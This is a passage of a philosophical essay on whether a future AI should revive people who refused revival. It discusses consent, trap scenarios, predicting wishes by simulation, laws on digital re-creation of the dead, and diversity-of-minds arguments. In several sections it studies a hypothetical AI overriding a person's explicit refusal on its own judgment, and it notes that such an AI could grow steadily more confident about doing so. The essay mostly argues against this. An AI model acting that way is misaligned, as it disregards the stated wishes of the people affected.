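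Critics also object that the consent may never come, since the bookkeeper might die from a fault in the procedure before the AI can ask her. Chwang answers that we can judge an act by how things turn out or by what the person acting could reasonably expect, but we must treat earlier and later consent alike. If we judge by outcomes, earlier consent faces the same problem, because someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed to an operation when she had refused it. If we judge by reasonable expectations, a surgeon with good evidence of consent acts permissibly, and so does an AI that had very good reason to expect the bookkeeper's approval.

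This is a fair defence of subsequent consent, but it doesn't support reviving everyone. If expectations justify the revival, the AI needs a good reason to expect each person's approval before it wakes them, and asking them afterwards only checks whether it was right. If outcomes justify it, the AI is taking a risk with people who said no. If it revives 100 billion people and 1 per cent of them mind, it will have wronged a billion people.

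The proposal works better for dead people who left no view on revival. John Stuart Mill thought a bystander could seize a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that if the man then condemns the interference, the bystander must not interfere again, but the first interference was still justified if the bystander didn't know the man would refuse. An AI that revived someone who had left no view might use the same defence, and would have to let that person die again on request. It can't use this defence for the bookkeeper, because it has read her form.

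### When should the AI ask?

An hour after waking, the bookkeeper is frightened and knows almost nothing about 2240. After ten years she knows a great deal, but she has also made friends and settled in, and her approval may be a product of the revival she is supposed to be judging. Asking her after a month may not avoid either problem, because she may still know too little and may already have been changed by her new life.

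Chwang lists mind control among the main objections to subsequent consent. If approval afterwards were enough, anyone could do as they liked to a person and then brainwash her into approving. Chwang argues that such objections apply equally to earlier consent, and a person can certainly be brainwashed before an act as well as after it. We would ignore her agreement in both cases. But the bookkeeper has changed through living in a new place, as most people do, rather than through brainwashing, and it's hard to say which of the changes the AI should ignore.

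The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and it also changes what you care about. Having a first child is the standard example. Before the birth, you don't know what being a parent will be like for you, and you can't simply rely on your present goals to decide, because they may change when you become a parent. For instance, you might now want above all to travel the world, but care less about it once you have a child.

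Revival in a distant century would probably be transformative too, as Story (2024) argues in *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations*. Someone living in 400 BCE could not have confidently judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be. Story uses this point against people who sign up for cryonics because they are sure they would benefit. It applies equally to the bookkeeper if she refused because she was sure she wouldn't benefit.

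But it doesn't make her refusal irrational. Paul thinks people can reasonably choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. If so, someone can presumably also reasonably refuse one because she doesn't want to find out or wants to stay who she is.

The revived woman has the knowledge the bookkeeper lacked, but she isn't a neutral judge either. A common way to test whether a policy has made people better off is to let them judge for themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this test may not give a single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Someone who is glad to have become a parent might have been equally glad to stay childless.

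Revival makes the test even less useful, because the AI can only ask people it has revived. If it revives a thousand people who had refused revival and 900 are glad, it can cite those 900 in favour of its decision. If it leaves them all dead, none of them can thank it, even if all thousand were right to refuse. An AI that learned only from the answers it received would therefore become steadily more confident about overriding refusals.

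Paul and Sunstein suggest going by welfare when people's own judgments don't settle the matter. But theories of welfare disagree about the bookkeeper, and even a clear result in favour of revival wouldn't give the AI permission. If neither the woman who refused nor the woman who wakes is in a position to judge, someone still has to decide, and the decision is about the bookkeeper's own life.

### Can she always die again?

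In 1964 Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics, answered people worried about waking up in a future they disliked: "they can then destroy themselves, or else climb back into the freezer". The proposal to revive everyone and ask them relies on the same answer.

But choosing to die is much harder than staying dead. The bookkeeper doesn't have to do anything to stay dead while she is in the freezer, but once she is awake she has to ask for her own death, perhaps in front of a husband who has waited two years for her and begs her to stay. Story notes that some revived people might be deeply miserable and still be unwilling to end their lives. They would be worse off than if nobody had woken them, even though they could choose to die. A devout objector might not have that choice, because the faith that led her to refuse revival may also forbid suicide.

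The AI could reverse the default, so that everyone it revives dies again after a month unless they ask to stay. This would spare the bookkeeper from having to ask to die, but it would also kill anyone too confused or undecided to answer.

Revived people may also be unable to end their lives. A person is in what Story calls a Trap Situation if her life has permanently stopped being worth living and she doesn't have the capacity to end it. Some people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are already in one. Story uses the idea to challenge the claim that cryonics is weakly dominant, a game theory term for an option that never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. The argument for this is that at worst you stay dead, as you would have been anyway. Any real possibility of being revived into a Trap Situation, however small, refutes the claim.

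*Cryonics: The Trap Objection* (Story, 2022) gives several examples. In one, preservation has damaged a woman's brain, and advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia. In another, she can't adjust to a strange society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban. In a third, future scientists use barbaric methods to study her as a rare specimen. The 2024 paper describes a company that uploads people to a virtual world running at 10,000 times normal speed and won't let its profitable residents leave. If the company runs it for fifty years, they live through 500,000 years of unbearable tedium.

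Story doesn't count every imaginable horror. We might be living in a simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonics users for billions of years, but no evidence supports this, so we can ignore it. A botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before a final death is hardly worse than no revival. The examples above count because people sometimes harm others when it is useful to them, and companies already run virtual worlds that some people find unbearably tedious.

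One reply is that a society able to revive the dead would probably be too decent to trap them. Story says this may be true, but nobody can be certain of it, and decent people could trap them by accident. A virtual world might ban suicide for generally good reasons, such as protecting residents who would soon feel better, but the ban might still be disastrous for someone from another century.

The forum post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* reports a slightly different answer from two cryonics organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, which said that a bad, apathetic world wouldn't put any effort into reviving people. That may be true of an apathetic society, but a cruel one might want specimens, as in Story's example. The post expresses more concern about a well-meaning society that would revive someone and then refuse to let them die, as many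 societies now refuse terminally ill people.

Even a tiny risk of a trap could change the AI's calculation. With even odds that the bookkeeper would welcome her new life, revival had an expected value of 17.5 points (half of 40 minus half of 5). If a trap would mean a loss of 10,000 points, a chance of about one in 570 would cancel that. Story thinks we may not be able to say yet whether cryonics is a risk worth taking, because nobody can quantify the chance of a trap.

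The AI of 2240 can judge the risk of her being trapped better than someone signing up today, because it knows its own intentions and can see the society around it. It may be able to rule out most traps for the next few years. But if it can keep her healthy indefinitely, she will also need a way out in 2540, when another AI may be in charge under other laws. The AI can offer to let her die again only as far as it has the power to keep that offer, and she would have to rely on it without ever having agreed to do so.

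### Conditions for being woken

The forum post proposes that people should be able to say in advance when a company may revive them. Its author originally wouldn't sign up without a guaranteed right to die, and thought many others felt the same. According to an Alcor representative, most members already submit a Statement of Revival Preferences, though Alcor can't guarantee that anyone will follow it so many years later. One commenter remembered a ten-page form that asked whether uploading was acceptable and how many other people had to be revived first. Some people also wanted Alcor to thaw them for good in some circumstances, such as if their families had not been preserved, but another commenter recalled Alcor saying it couldn't do this.

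Conditions like these would have helped the bookkeeper. She could have agreed to revival only if she would be healthy, among people she knew and free to die whenever she liked. If the AI then found that it could meet all her conditions, it would have her consent before it woke her. People who died before such forms existed never had this chance, but an AI could still look in their letters for the conditions they might have set.

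The AI can check some conditions in 2240, such as whether it can mend her heart. It can only estimate whether she will always be free to die, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards. If her permission depended on a guarantee of that freedom, an honest AI might have to leave her frozen.

### Could the AI predict her answer instead?

Turchin's rule that the AI should never bring to life a model of someone who doesn't want resurrection would avoid waking objectors. It assumes that the AI can read the preference from a stored model without waking anyone. But a record of what the bookkeeper wanted when she died would mostly repeat what is on her form. The AI still wouldn't know whether she would mind being alive after a month in 2240, because her brain contains no record of an experience she never had.

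So the AI would have to work out the answer, and Turchin's discussion of suffering suggests why this is difficult. Suppose a man in the simulated past has toothache all night and must decide in the morning whether to pay for an implant. If the AI simulates the whole night, it can easily predict his decision. If it skips the night to spare him the pain, it has to pick his decision at random. Turchin adds that if an AI could predict people's future states of mind without a simulation, it would have no need to simulate humanity at all. Similarly, the AI can either simulate the bookkeeper's month in detail or guess how it would go.

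You can sometimes predict a person's reaction well enough without simulating them, as when you guess that a friend will hate a party. The AI could first test its predictions on people who had asked for revival, by predicting what each would say after a month, waking them and checking how often it was right. But these volunteers would be a poor guide to objectors, since they wanted to come back.

Suppose an AI could correctly predict, for 95 per cent of objectors, whether they would mind having been revived, and that one objector in ten wouldn't mind. Among 1,000 objectors, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 who wouldn't mind, and wrongly pick 45 of the 900 who would. If it revived all 140, nearly a third would mind. Even a correct prediction shows only hypothetical consent, which doesn't cancel a refusal.

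To do better, the AI would need a more detailed model. It might have to work out how the bookkeeper's grief for the people she had lost would change over the month, and whether she would come to like her neighbours. A rough model of her opinions is presumably no more conscious than a questionnaire. But if Chalmers is right that anything with the same causal organisation as a conscious brain is also conscious, a perfect running model of her would feel everything she felt. Nobody knows how detailed a model can be without feeling anything.

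The risk is greatest for people whose answers are least certain. A rough model is enough if a woman's letters make her answer obvious, but if she would be torn, the AI needs much more detail to predict her answer and is more likely to create a conscious being in the process.

If an upload can be the original person, such a model might be the bookkeeper herself. The AI would then have woken her to find out whether she would mind being woken. If it switched the model off after getting its answer, it might be killing a woman who had just said she wanted to stay alive. If it let her go on living, it would have revived her first and asked afterwards.

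## What do surveys and laws say about re-creating the dead without consent?

Companies already sell re-creations of the dead, made from messages, recordings and photographs. An AI might one day rebuild a person from the same kinds of traces. But a re-creation presumably has no mind, so there is nobody to ask afterwards whether she objects, and no new life that might make up for overriding a refusal. If making one is bad for the dead person, it must be because of something in the life she had, most obviously what she wanted.

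Views on re-creations are therefore a fair measure of how much people care about the wishes of the dead when the dead have nothing else to gain or lose, but they are little help in deciding how much those wishes should count against another fifty years of life.

### What the public accepts

De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) is about the work of Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University. In August 2023, Iwasaki surveyed 222 adults in the United States. They read about Catherine, who dies in a car crash in her twenties. Her friends are thinking of paying a company to re-create her as a "virtual android" with her looks and way of thinking, but they don't know what she would have wanted. Respondents rated how acceptable this would be for society on a five-point scale, first as described and then assuming her parents agreed. Before a final rating, Iwasaki told about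 half of the respondents, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed to this while alive, and told the rest that she had refused.

| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had refused | 3% | 8% | 89% |

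The 3 per cent was three people out of 108. Iwasaki expected consent to make a difference, but told De Gruyter that the size of the gap was surprising.

Only 28 per cent of respondents said that in Catherine's place they would agree to be re-created, while 59 per cent said they would not. If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least one respondent in six must have accepted re-creation for Catherine because she had agreed to it, even though they would have rejected it for themselves.

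The study is small and concerns one young woman and one odd product. It also had no control group that gave a second rating without learning Catherine's wishes, so some of the change might come from asking twice. But the gap between 58 and 3 per cent is far too large to be sampling error. Respondents also treated silence much more like a refusal than like consent, and the agreement of Catherine's parents made up for only part of the difference.

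*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, a paper on American law, draws on another nationwide survey, which found broad support for educational uses and for memorials that the family controls, and overwhelming opposition to commercial or political uses, even by relatives. The support for family-controlled memorials is hard to reconcile with Iwasaki's results, since most of those respondents rejected an android meant to comfort Catherine's friends, even with her parents' approval. The difference may be due to the product, as someone could be happy for her children to keep a talking photograph of her and still be horrified by an android.

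### What chatbots can't tell us about revival

Iwasaki's 59 per cent are not necessarily objectors to revival, because an android would leave them dead. A man who thinks that a copy would be somebody else might refuse the android and still pay to have his own brain preserved and repaired. A dying mother might want no second life but record hours of herself so that her children can talk to a chatbot. The estimates that doctors and neuroscientists have given for revival concern whether it could work, not how many people want it.

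The effect of Catherine's refusal is more relevant. Respondents took it seriously although she would never feel anything again, which suggests that most people don't think a person's wishes lapse when she dies. But respecting it only deprived her friends of some comfort. Some respondents would probably change their minds if it also denied Catherine sixty more years that she might love. A researcher could test this fairly easily by rewriting the story so that Catherine wakes up.

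An AI that reads old documents will need to distinguish a person's wishes about the use of her likeness from her wishes about revival. A clause in a will that forbids holograms may show that the person disliked the idea of anyone copying her, which bears on reconstruction from records, but it is weak evidence that she would refuse the repair of her own brain. Similarly, a contract that lets a studio use an actor's face does not give anyone permission to revive him.

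### Christopher Pelkey's forgiveness

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an unarmed 37-year-old, during a road-rage confrontation at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Arizona allows a victim's family to speak about the victim before sentencing, and Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, gathered 48 statements from people who had known him but struggled to write her own. She told Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, that she hadn't forgiven Horcasitas and didn't want to say she had, but that she could hear her brother forgiving him.

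So she wrote a script for him. Her husband and a business partner turned it into a video, using Pelkey's funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of footage. They digitally trimmed his beard and removed the sunglasses from his hat. At the hearing in May 2025, the figure in the video first said that it was an AI version of Pelkey. It then told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness.

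The defence didn't object. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched what he had heard that day about Pelkey's character. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* calls this the presumptive term, the usual starting point for the offence, while Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, calls it the maximum.

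Pelkey died suddenly and left no known instructions about anything like this. In Religion Unplugged's *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits and the ethics researcher Daniel Feldman ask whether he would have been comfortable with the script. They answer that one can only infer this from what he said and did. Wales knew her brother's faith and had spent months talking to his friends, so she had decent evidence of what he would have said, but much less evidence that he would have wanted it delivered by a machine.

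Either can exist without the other. Eisikovits and Feldman describe a concert that Israeli officials planned for the country's 2025 independence celebrations, in which AI versions of four dead singers were to perform beside a living one. The living singer pulled out, and the concert never took place. One of the dead singers might have loved the idea of performing after death and still have refused to sing for that government.

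Forgiveness is especially awkward to supply on someone's behalf because forgiving, like consenting, is something a person does. Wales may well have been right that her brother would have forgiven his killer, but that doesn't mean he did. If Pelkey had been in a coma, few people would think his sister could forgive Horcasitas for him. The judge seems to have confused predicted forgiveness with actual forgiveness when he spoke of "obvious forgiveness".

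On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The judges wrote that the video showed a version of Pelkey created "from the imaginings of the victim's sister", as CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports. They did not object to the video's real footage of Pelkey, but found the part in which he appeared to say things he had never said too unreliable for a judge to use in sentencing. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, had argued that the video gave the words an authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud.

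Wales doesn't deny that the video was powerful. She told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge and would read the same script herself at a new hearing. That hearing may not happen, because prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

The ruling rests on the defendant's right to a fair hearing and doesn't give Pelkey any say over his likeness. If Wales is right about what the law allows, she can still attribute the same words to him as long as she uses her own voice. While making the video, Wales also recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needs clear audio of her. The recording is better evidence of her wishes than her brother left of his, though it isn't formal consent.

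### Val Kilmer's last film

The actor Val Kilmer left far more evidence of his wishes. About five years before he died in April 2025, filmmakers cast him as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest, in *As Deep as the Grave*, a drama about two archaeologists in the American Southwest, but he was too ill with throat cancer to reach the set. The director, Coerte Voorhees, completed a cut without the character but thought his absence was a glaring problem, and in 2025 approached Kilmer's daughter Mercedes about using AI, according to eWeek's *AI Brings Val Kilmer Back for One Final Performance in New Drama*. The filmmakers say that Kilmer's estate approved the project, supplied material for it and received payment. They expect to release the film in 2027, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026).

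Kilmer clearly agreed to play the part. He had also worked with a company on an AI version of his voice, which he used when he returned to an old role in *Top Gun: Maverick* in 2022. Extra's *First Look at Val Kilmer’s New AI Role* (2026) quotes him as grateful for it, because cancer had made it hard for people to understand him. The filmmakers have publicly relied on his family for the further step from a restored voice to a whole performance after his death. TheWrap's *Val Kilmer’s Daughter Defends Late Actor’s AI Film Performance* reports an interview in which Mercedes Kilmer says her father came to see the technology as a chance to "set a precedent". She considers the film ethical partly because he agreed while he was alive, according to The A.V. Club.

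She may be right, and she knew him far better than his critics did. But agreeing to the voice is different from agreeing to the film. The voice gave him back something he had lost, and he was alive to reject it if it sounded wrong. In the film, AI produces everything he appears to do, and he can't ask for changes. Since his estate was paid, it would also help to have his agreement in his own words.

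The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, doesn't require that a performer consented to a digital replica before death. Without that consent, permission must come from an authorised representative or the union itself, as Manila Bulletin's *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026) reports. The filmmakers say they followed these rules. Requiring someone's permission restrains producers, but it is less useful as evidence of what the dead person wanted, particularly when the permission comes from a union official who may never have met the performer.

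In *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, an analysis for the Prindle Institute, Burkett (2026) asks whether re-creating Kilmer was bad for him. Burkett begins with the desire theory. Kilmer wanted to be in the film, so putting him in it frustrates no desire of his, whereas re-creating an actor who had said no might well be a harm. But desires about the future pose a problem for this theory, because Burkett once wanted to be a lawyer and is clearly not worse off now for being a philosopher. Concurrentism avoids implying otherwise by ignoring desires a person no longer has, but it also implies that re-creating even an unwilling actor could not harm him. Burkett concludes that anyone who accepts such a rule and still objects to the practice needs another reason.

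The first step is slightly hasty, because wanting to be in a film may mean wanting to act in it, and generating the performance can't satisfy that wish. Similarly, a woman who wants to climb Everest doesn't get her wish if her friends carry her photograph to the top. But Voorhees says Kilmer thought the story was important and wanted his name on it, which the film can give him.

Another reason is that using an actor's face against his refusal may wrong him without harming him. This also applies to Kilmer, because his wish to be in the film isn't by itself permission for any particular way of putting him in it.

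### Who may consent under the law?

Both families acted as though the permission was theirs to give, and the law largely supports them. In the United States the main protection is the right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of one's name, face or voice. In several states this right continues after death and passes to heirs as property.

Louisiana's right of publicity, enacted in 2022, lasts fifty years after death and expressly covers digital replicas, according to *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the California Law Review. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to the state's right of publicity, which lasts ten years after death, or longer if the heirs keep using it commercially.

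In California the right lasts for seventy years. AB 1836, which became law in September 2024, requires studios to get consent from whoever holds a dead performer's rights before putting a replica of the performer into a film or recording. Jodi Long, a vice president of SAG-AFTRA, which sponsored the bill, had told a Senate committee that people should be able to die without fear of becoming "someone else’s unpaid digital puppet". Performers can use a will or contract to choose who holds the rights, which otherwise go to the surviving spouse, children or other close family. Exceptions include news, documentary and satire.

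Because these laws treat a likeness as property, a refusal made in life protects someone mainly if she builds it into how she leaves that property. The actor Robin Williams left his publicity rights to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for twenty-five years after his death. If another actor only tells her children that she never wants to be a hologram, and then leaves them everything, they could sue a studio for making one, but they could also sell it permission. Her refusal then depends on their goodwill.

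Most of this law comes from the states. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas lasting up to seventy years after death. Heirs could license that right, so the bill has the same weakness.

European Union law protects the dead even less. The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to them and leaves member states to make their own rules. France lets people leave directions about whether others may keep, delete or share their personal data after they die. This comes closer than the American laws to letting a person refuse in her own name, but it covers the data and not the finished imitation. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial. Viewers would then know that the Kilmer on the screen was a re-creation, but the disclosure rule doesn't require the publisher to get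 anyone's permission.

Online sellers in China have offered AI "resurrections" for anything from 10 yuan to more than 10,000 around the Qingming festival, when families visit their ancestors' graves. Under Article 994 of the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue anyone who misuses the dead person's name or likeness, or harms their reputation or privacy. If no spouse, child or parent is alive, other close relatives can sue. The article sets no time limit, so in practice the protection ends when the last close relative dies. It also leaves a gap, because the relatives who could sue are often the customers. If a widower orders a talking video of a wife who had hated the idea, her parents or children might object, but no one is required to represent her wishes.

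Most of these laws would do little for the bookkeeper. California's, for example, covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, and hers had none. For people like her, *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* proposes that courts presume relatives may use a dead person's data for memorials and education, but for nothing else without explicit consent. Evidence of the person's wishes could overturn the presumption. Her husband could then talk to a chatbot of her in the evenings, unless she had left some sign that she would have hated it.

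Her donation form might not be that sign, because it concerns her brain, not her letters or voice. Someone who cares about both should give separate instructions for each. Iwasaki admits that such instructions currently have uncertain legal force, but thinks they are still worth writing down because the family will know what the person wanted.

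## If diversity of minds is valuable, whom does that give reason to revive?

If the AI also cares how many different kinds of mind there are, it might want to revive the bookkeeper because nobody alive in 2240 thinks quite as she did, even though she refused revival and even if it would not benefit her.

People might value diversity of minds for three different reasons. They might think it is useful, because people who think differently notice different things. They might think it is good in itself, so that a world with many kinds of mind is better than an equally happy one with few, even if the variety helps nobody. Or they might think that no new mind could make up for the loss of an existing one. An AI that wanted only useful minds could ignore a unique one that had nothing to teach it. If it instead thought every mind was irreplaceable, it would care about ordinary people as much as unusual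 ones.

### Diversity as something useful

*Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, argues that preserving brains would be useful because it would make future society wiser and more diverse, and compares this advance to writing and printing. Its reasons are that 57 million people die each year, that much of what they learned never gets into anything they say or make, and that other people rediscover only some of it. It adds that each brain has an astronomical number of connections that no other brain shares.

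But this is an argument for offering preservation to people who want it, and the author repeatedly calls it a personal choice. The argument also doesn't always require reviving anyone. The author's mother, a Christian, would gladly have left her memories to her family but would not have wanted to be revived, and the author has met people of several faiths who feel the same. An AI that can read a brain well enough to revive someone could presumably find out what that person knew without waking them, but it would still need their permission. When the bookkeeper gave her brain to dementia research, she did not agree to let strangers look through her memories of her marriage.

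A living person can do things that memories can't, such as give an opinion on a new problem. But a person's usefulness to others is a poor reason to override their refusal. A hospital short of surgeons isn't allowed to force a retired one back to work.

### Does a repeated life add anything?

If diversity is good in itself, a world loses something when its lives repeat, even if nobody in it minds. The physicist Adrian Kent tests this with a thought experiment in *Replication Ethics* (2017). Alice and many others are twenty-one and dying. Technicians have time to scan their brains and can then run them as conscious emulations in sealed computers, where each will have a good life that no outsider ever sees. The technicians can run a thousand people once each, or run Alice a thousand times, with every copy living exactly the same life. Copying Alice is probably cheaper, so if every good life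 adds the same value, they should copy her.

Kent describes two ways of resisting this. On "replication futility", running Alice again adds nothing. On "replication inferiority", it adds something, but less than running somebody new. Boredom can't explain this resistance, because no copy of Alice knows about the others. Kent would welcome an extra year of life as an emulation, but would feel at best muted gratitude for a promise to run the same year again on other machines. Some of the resistance may be about fairness, since Alice gets a thousand lives and Bob gets none.

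If an exact copy of Alice adds little value, so does a copy who once sees a slightly different shade of red. An AI told only to ignore exact duplicates would probably fill the universe with trivial variations on one life. Anyone who wants an AI to value diversity therefore has to give it a way to measure how different two lives are.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, builds this idea into a theory of how good a population is. We can picture all the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each happy experience lights up its own point and those nearby, but the brighter a region already is, the less value further light adds. In a simplified version, x units of light in one region are worth x/(x + 1). Three units in the same region are worth 0.75, while one unit in each of three separate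 regions is worth 0.5, or 1.5 in total.

One argument for the theory is that few people would choose an extremely long life spent reliving their best moment, even if they never got bored. The theory also avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any population of wonderful ones. Barely good experiences can light only a small part of the wheel, however many there are. Chappell's *Value Holism* also explores diversity as a way to avoid that conclusion. A critic, in *The Reified Referent*, thinks variety could be useful but worries that valuing it might encourage greater extremes of pleasure and pain.

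The theory gives an AI little reason to look for unusual people among the dead, because repetition matters only when the number of copies is enormous. Suppose it took trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. Fewer than a trillion people have ever lived, so each happy life would add almost its full value. MacAskill, in replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, says that even a perfect copy of a life adds almost as much as the original. An AI that followed the theory would therefore care much more about whether the bookkeeper would be happy than about whether she was unusual.

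The theory also counts lives that are already over. Forethought suggests that if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had existed, creating something new would be more valuable. The bookkeeper's first eighty-four years already count toward diversity, so reviving her would add only what she went on to experience in 2240.

Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, objects that making a uniform world more varied means giving someone a worse life without giving anyone a better one. MacAskill replies that people accept the same trade within a life when they give up some perfect moments for variety, and he suggests that, morally, perhaps we are all living one life. This idea would be dangerous for an AI deciding whether to override a refusal, because if everyone is one person, the bookkeeper's refusal has about as much authority as a man's reluctance to keep a dental appointment he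 made the day before.

### A simple measure

An AI that cared more about rarity could use a simpler rule, measuring the diversity a mind would add by how much it differs from the most similar living mind.

Suppose Ada, an accountant from the bookkeeper's town, is alive in 2240. The AI can revive either the bookkeeper or Beth, a colleague of Ada's who shared most of her tastes and opinions. On a scale where 0 means identical, Ada and Beth are 1 apart, and the bookkeeper is 8 from each. Reviving Beth adds 1 and reviving the bookkeeper adds 8, so the rule favours the bookkeeper.

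Beth scores badly only because Ada is already alive. If Beth were alive and Ada were in the freezer, Ada would be the one adding 1. An AI that forgot this could make a bad mistake. Suppose all three women are dead, and the AI calculates that the world would lose 1 by leaving out only Ada, 1 by leaving out only Beth and 8 by leaving out only the bookkeeper. If it then left out both Ada and Beth, the loss would be 9, not the 2 it would get by adding their separate losses, because neither would be there to stand in for the other.

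McGinn defends a similar idea in *The Value of a Life*, using two species of bird that evolved separately but ended up indistinguishable. Losing one would be less bad than losing a species with no double, and McGinn thinks the value of a human life also depends partly on whether other people are just like that person. But a species has no feelings about going extinct, whereas being left dead could be just as bad for Beth however closely she resembles Ada.

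The bookkeeper's refusal may make her unusual. If the AI revives only people who wanted to be revived, the world fills up with people who are keen to live, and someone who thinks her life should have ended at eighty-four becomes rarer. So if the AI values diversity, each refusal it respects could give it a stronger reason to override the next.

Objectors may be common among the dead. The Brain Preservation Foundation cites informal surveys from 2012 in which only 1 per cent of people wanted to live beyond their biological lifespan, and a 2014 German survey in which up to 22 per cent could imagine having their brains preserved. If those figures are a fair guide, an AI that started with a random sample of the dead would find that enthusiasts were unusual.

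The result also depends on how much weight the AI gives the refusal. If it compared minds on a thousand equally important traits, refusing revival would be only one of them, and a volunteer with very odd beliefs about everything else might add more diversity than the bookkeeper. Someone would have to choose the traits and weights, and Kent warns that arguments for ranking people by similarity could be thinly coded attempts to dehumanise disliked groups. Kent also suggests that a sensible measure of difference between minds may put any two people now alive infinitely far apart. If the same is true of the dead, diversity gives the AI no more reason to revive the bookkeeper than to revive Beth.

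### Would the difference survive revival?

Suppose 5 of the bookkeeper's 8 points come from her attitude to death. If the AI repairs her will to live before waking her, as RomanS proposed, it destroys those 5 points and gains only 3. If it wakes her as she was, she may come to like 2240, in which case the 5 points disappear anyway. If she still wants to be dead and the AI lets her die again, it has all 8 points for about a month. To keep them longer, it would have to refuse to let her die, which would put her in one of Story's traps.

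However she felt about being alive, she would probably keep other unusual features, such as her jokes and her memories of a fifty-year marriage. So diversity could still give the AI some reason to revive her, but little of that reason would come from her being an objector. Her other differences might fade too. Turchin's simulated afterlife gradually upgrades people's minds so that they can cope with the new world, and fitting everyone for the same world would probably make them more alike.

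Leaving every objector dead could also do harm. If everyone alive had wanted more life, they might find it hard to take seriously the idea that a life can be complete, and might pass bad laws about dying. But people could encounter that idea without anyone reviving an objector. Some volunteers will want another century and no more, and some people born in 2240 may decide that lives should end. People could also read the bookkeeper's letter, as they still read Seneca on death.

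### Could new minds fill the gap?

The AI could also create new people, none of whom would have refused anything, and it wouldn't be limited to the kinds of people who have already lived. MacAskill thinks that even a joyful and diverse future might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its minds were based on human ones. An AI that wanted variety for its own sake should probably try kinds of mind that have never existed before it considered reviving the bookkeeper.

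The AI could even fill the gap the bookkeeper left by creating a woman at a distance of only 1 from her. Reviving the bookkeeper would then add 1 to diversity instead of 8. The AI would have to design this woman without copying the bookkeeper's brain or letters, because a replica might also violate the bookkeeper's refusal.

Turchin answers that newcomers can't replace the people we are attached to. That gives the bookkeeper's husband a good reason to want her back, rather than someone with a similar sense of humour, but it has little to do with diversity. A cryopreserved hermit whom nobody remembers may be far more unusual than a much-loved grandmother.

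Some theories of population favour continuing an old life over starting a new one. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley imagines a scientist who can either re-create Tutankhamun or create a new person, Bukayo. Tutankhamun's first life was worth 10, his second would be worth 9, and Bukayo's would be worth 10. If we simply add up welfare, creating Bukayo is better, because the total is 20 rather than 19.

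Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, say 4, for each separate life, so a new life improves the world only if its value exceeds that amount. If reviving Tutankhamun resumes his old life, Mina subtracts 4 once and gets 15. If she creates Bukayo, she subtracts 4 twice and gets 12, so she should revive Tutankhamun. But if the revived Tutankhamun counts as a new life, she subtracts 4 twice for that option too and gets 11, so she should create Bukayo.

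Thornley thinks this counts against such theories. Whether Tutankhamun's life has resumed may depend on how closely the new Tutankhamun resembles the old one, so the better choice could depend on whether he liked the taste of honey. Even if we accept this result, the advantage applies to anyone whose life resumes, so it gives the AI no reason to choose an objector over a volunteer.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen has a better explanation of why a newcomer might not be good enough. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If you would gladly destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you value the first statue only for how much beauty it has. Similarly, an AI that would accept any sufficiently similar woman in the bookkeeper's place cares about her diversity score, not about her.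 Some philosophers doubt that such examples support Cohen. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that ordinary theories of value fit our judgments about his cases just as well.

But Cohen's bias is towards keeping things that exist, and a dead person may not exist. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we would have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* if we could, but Cohen's principle doesn't give us that reason. Likewise, the principle may give the AI a reason to keep the bookkeeper's brain safe without giving it a reason to wake her. It also seems to count against repairing her will, if her brain still holds the outlook that led her to refuse. Cohen also briefly considers the idea that we must accept some things as given, and someone who thinks her life is complete might say this about her own death.

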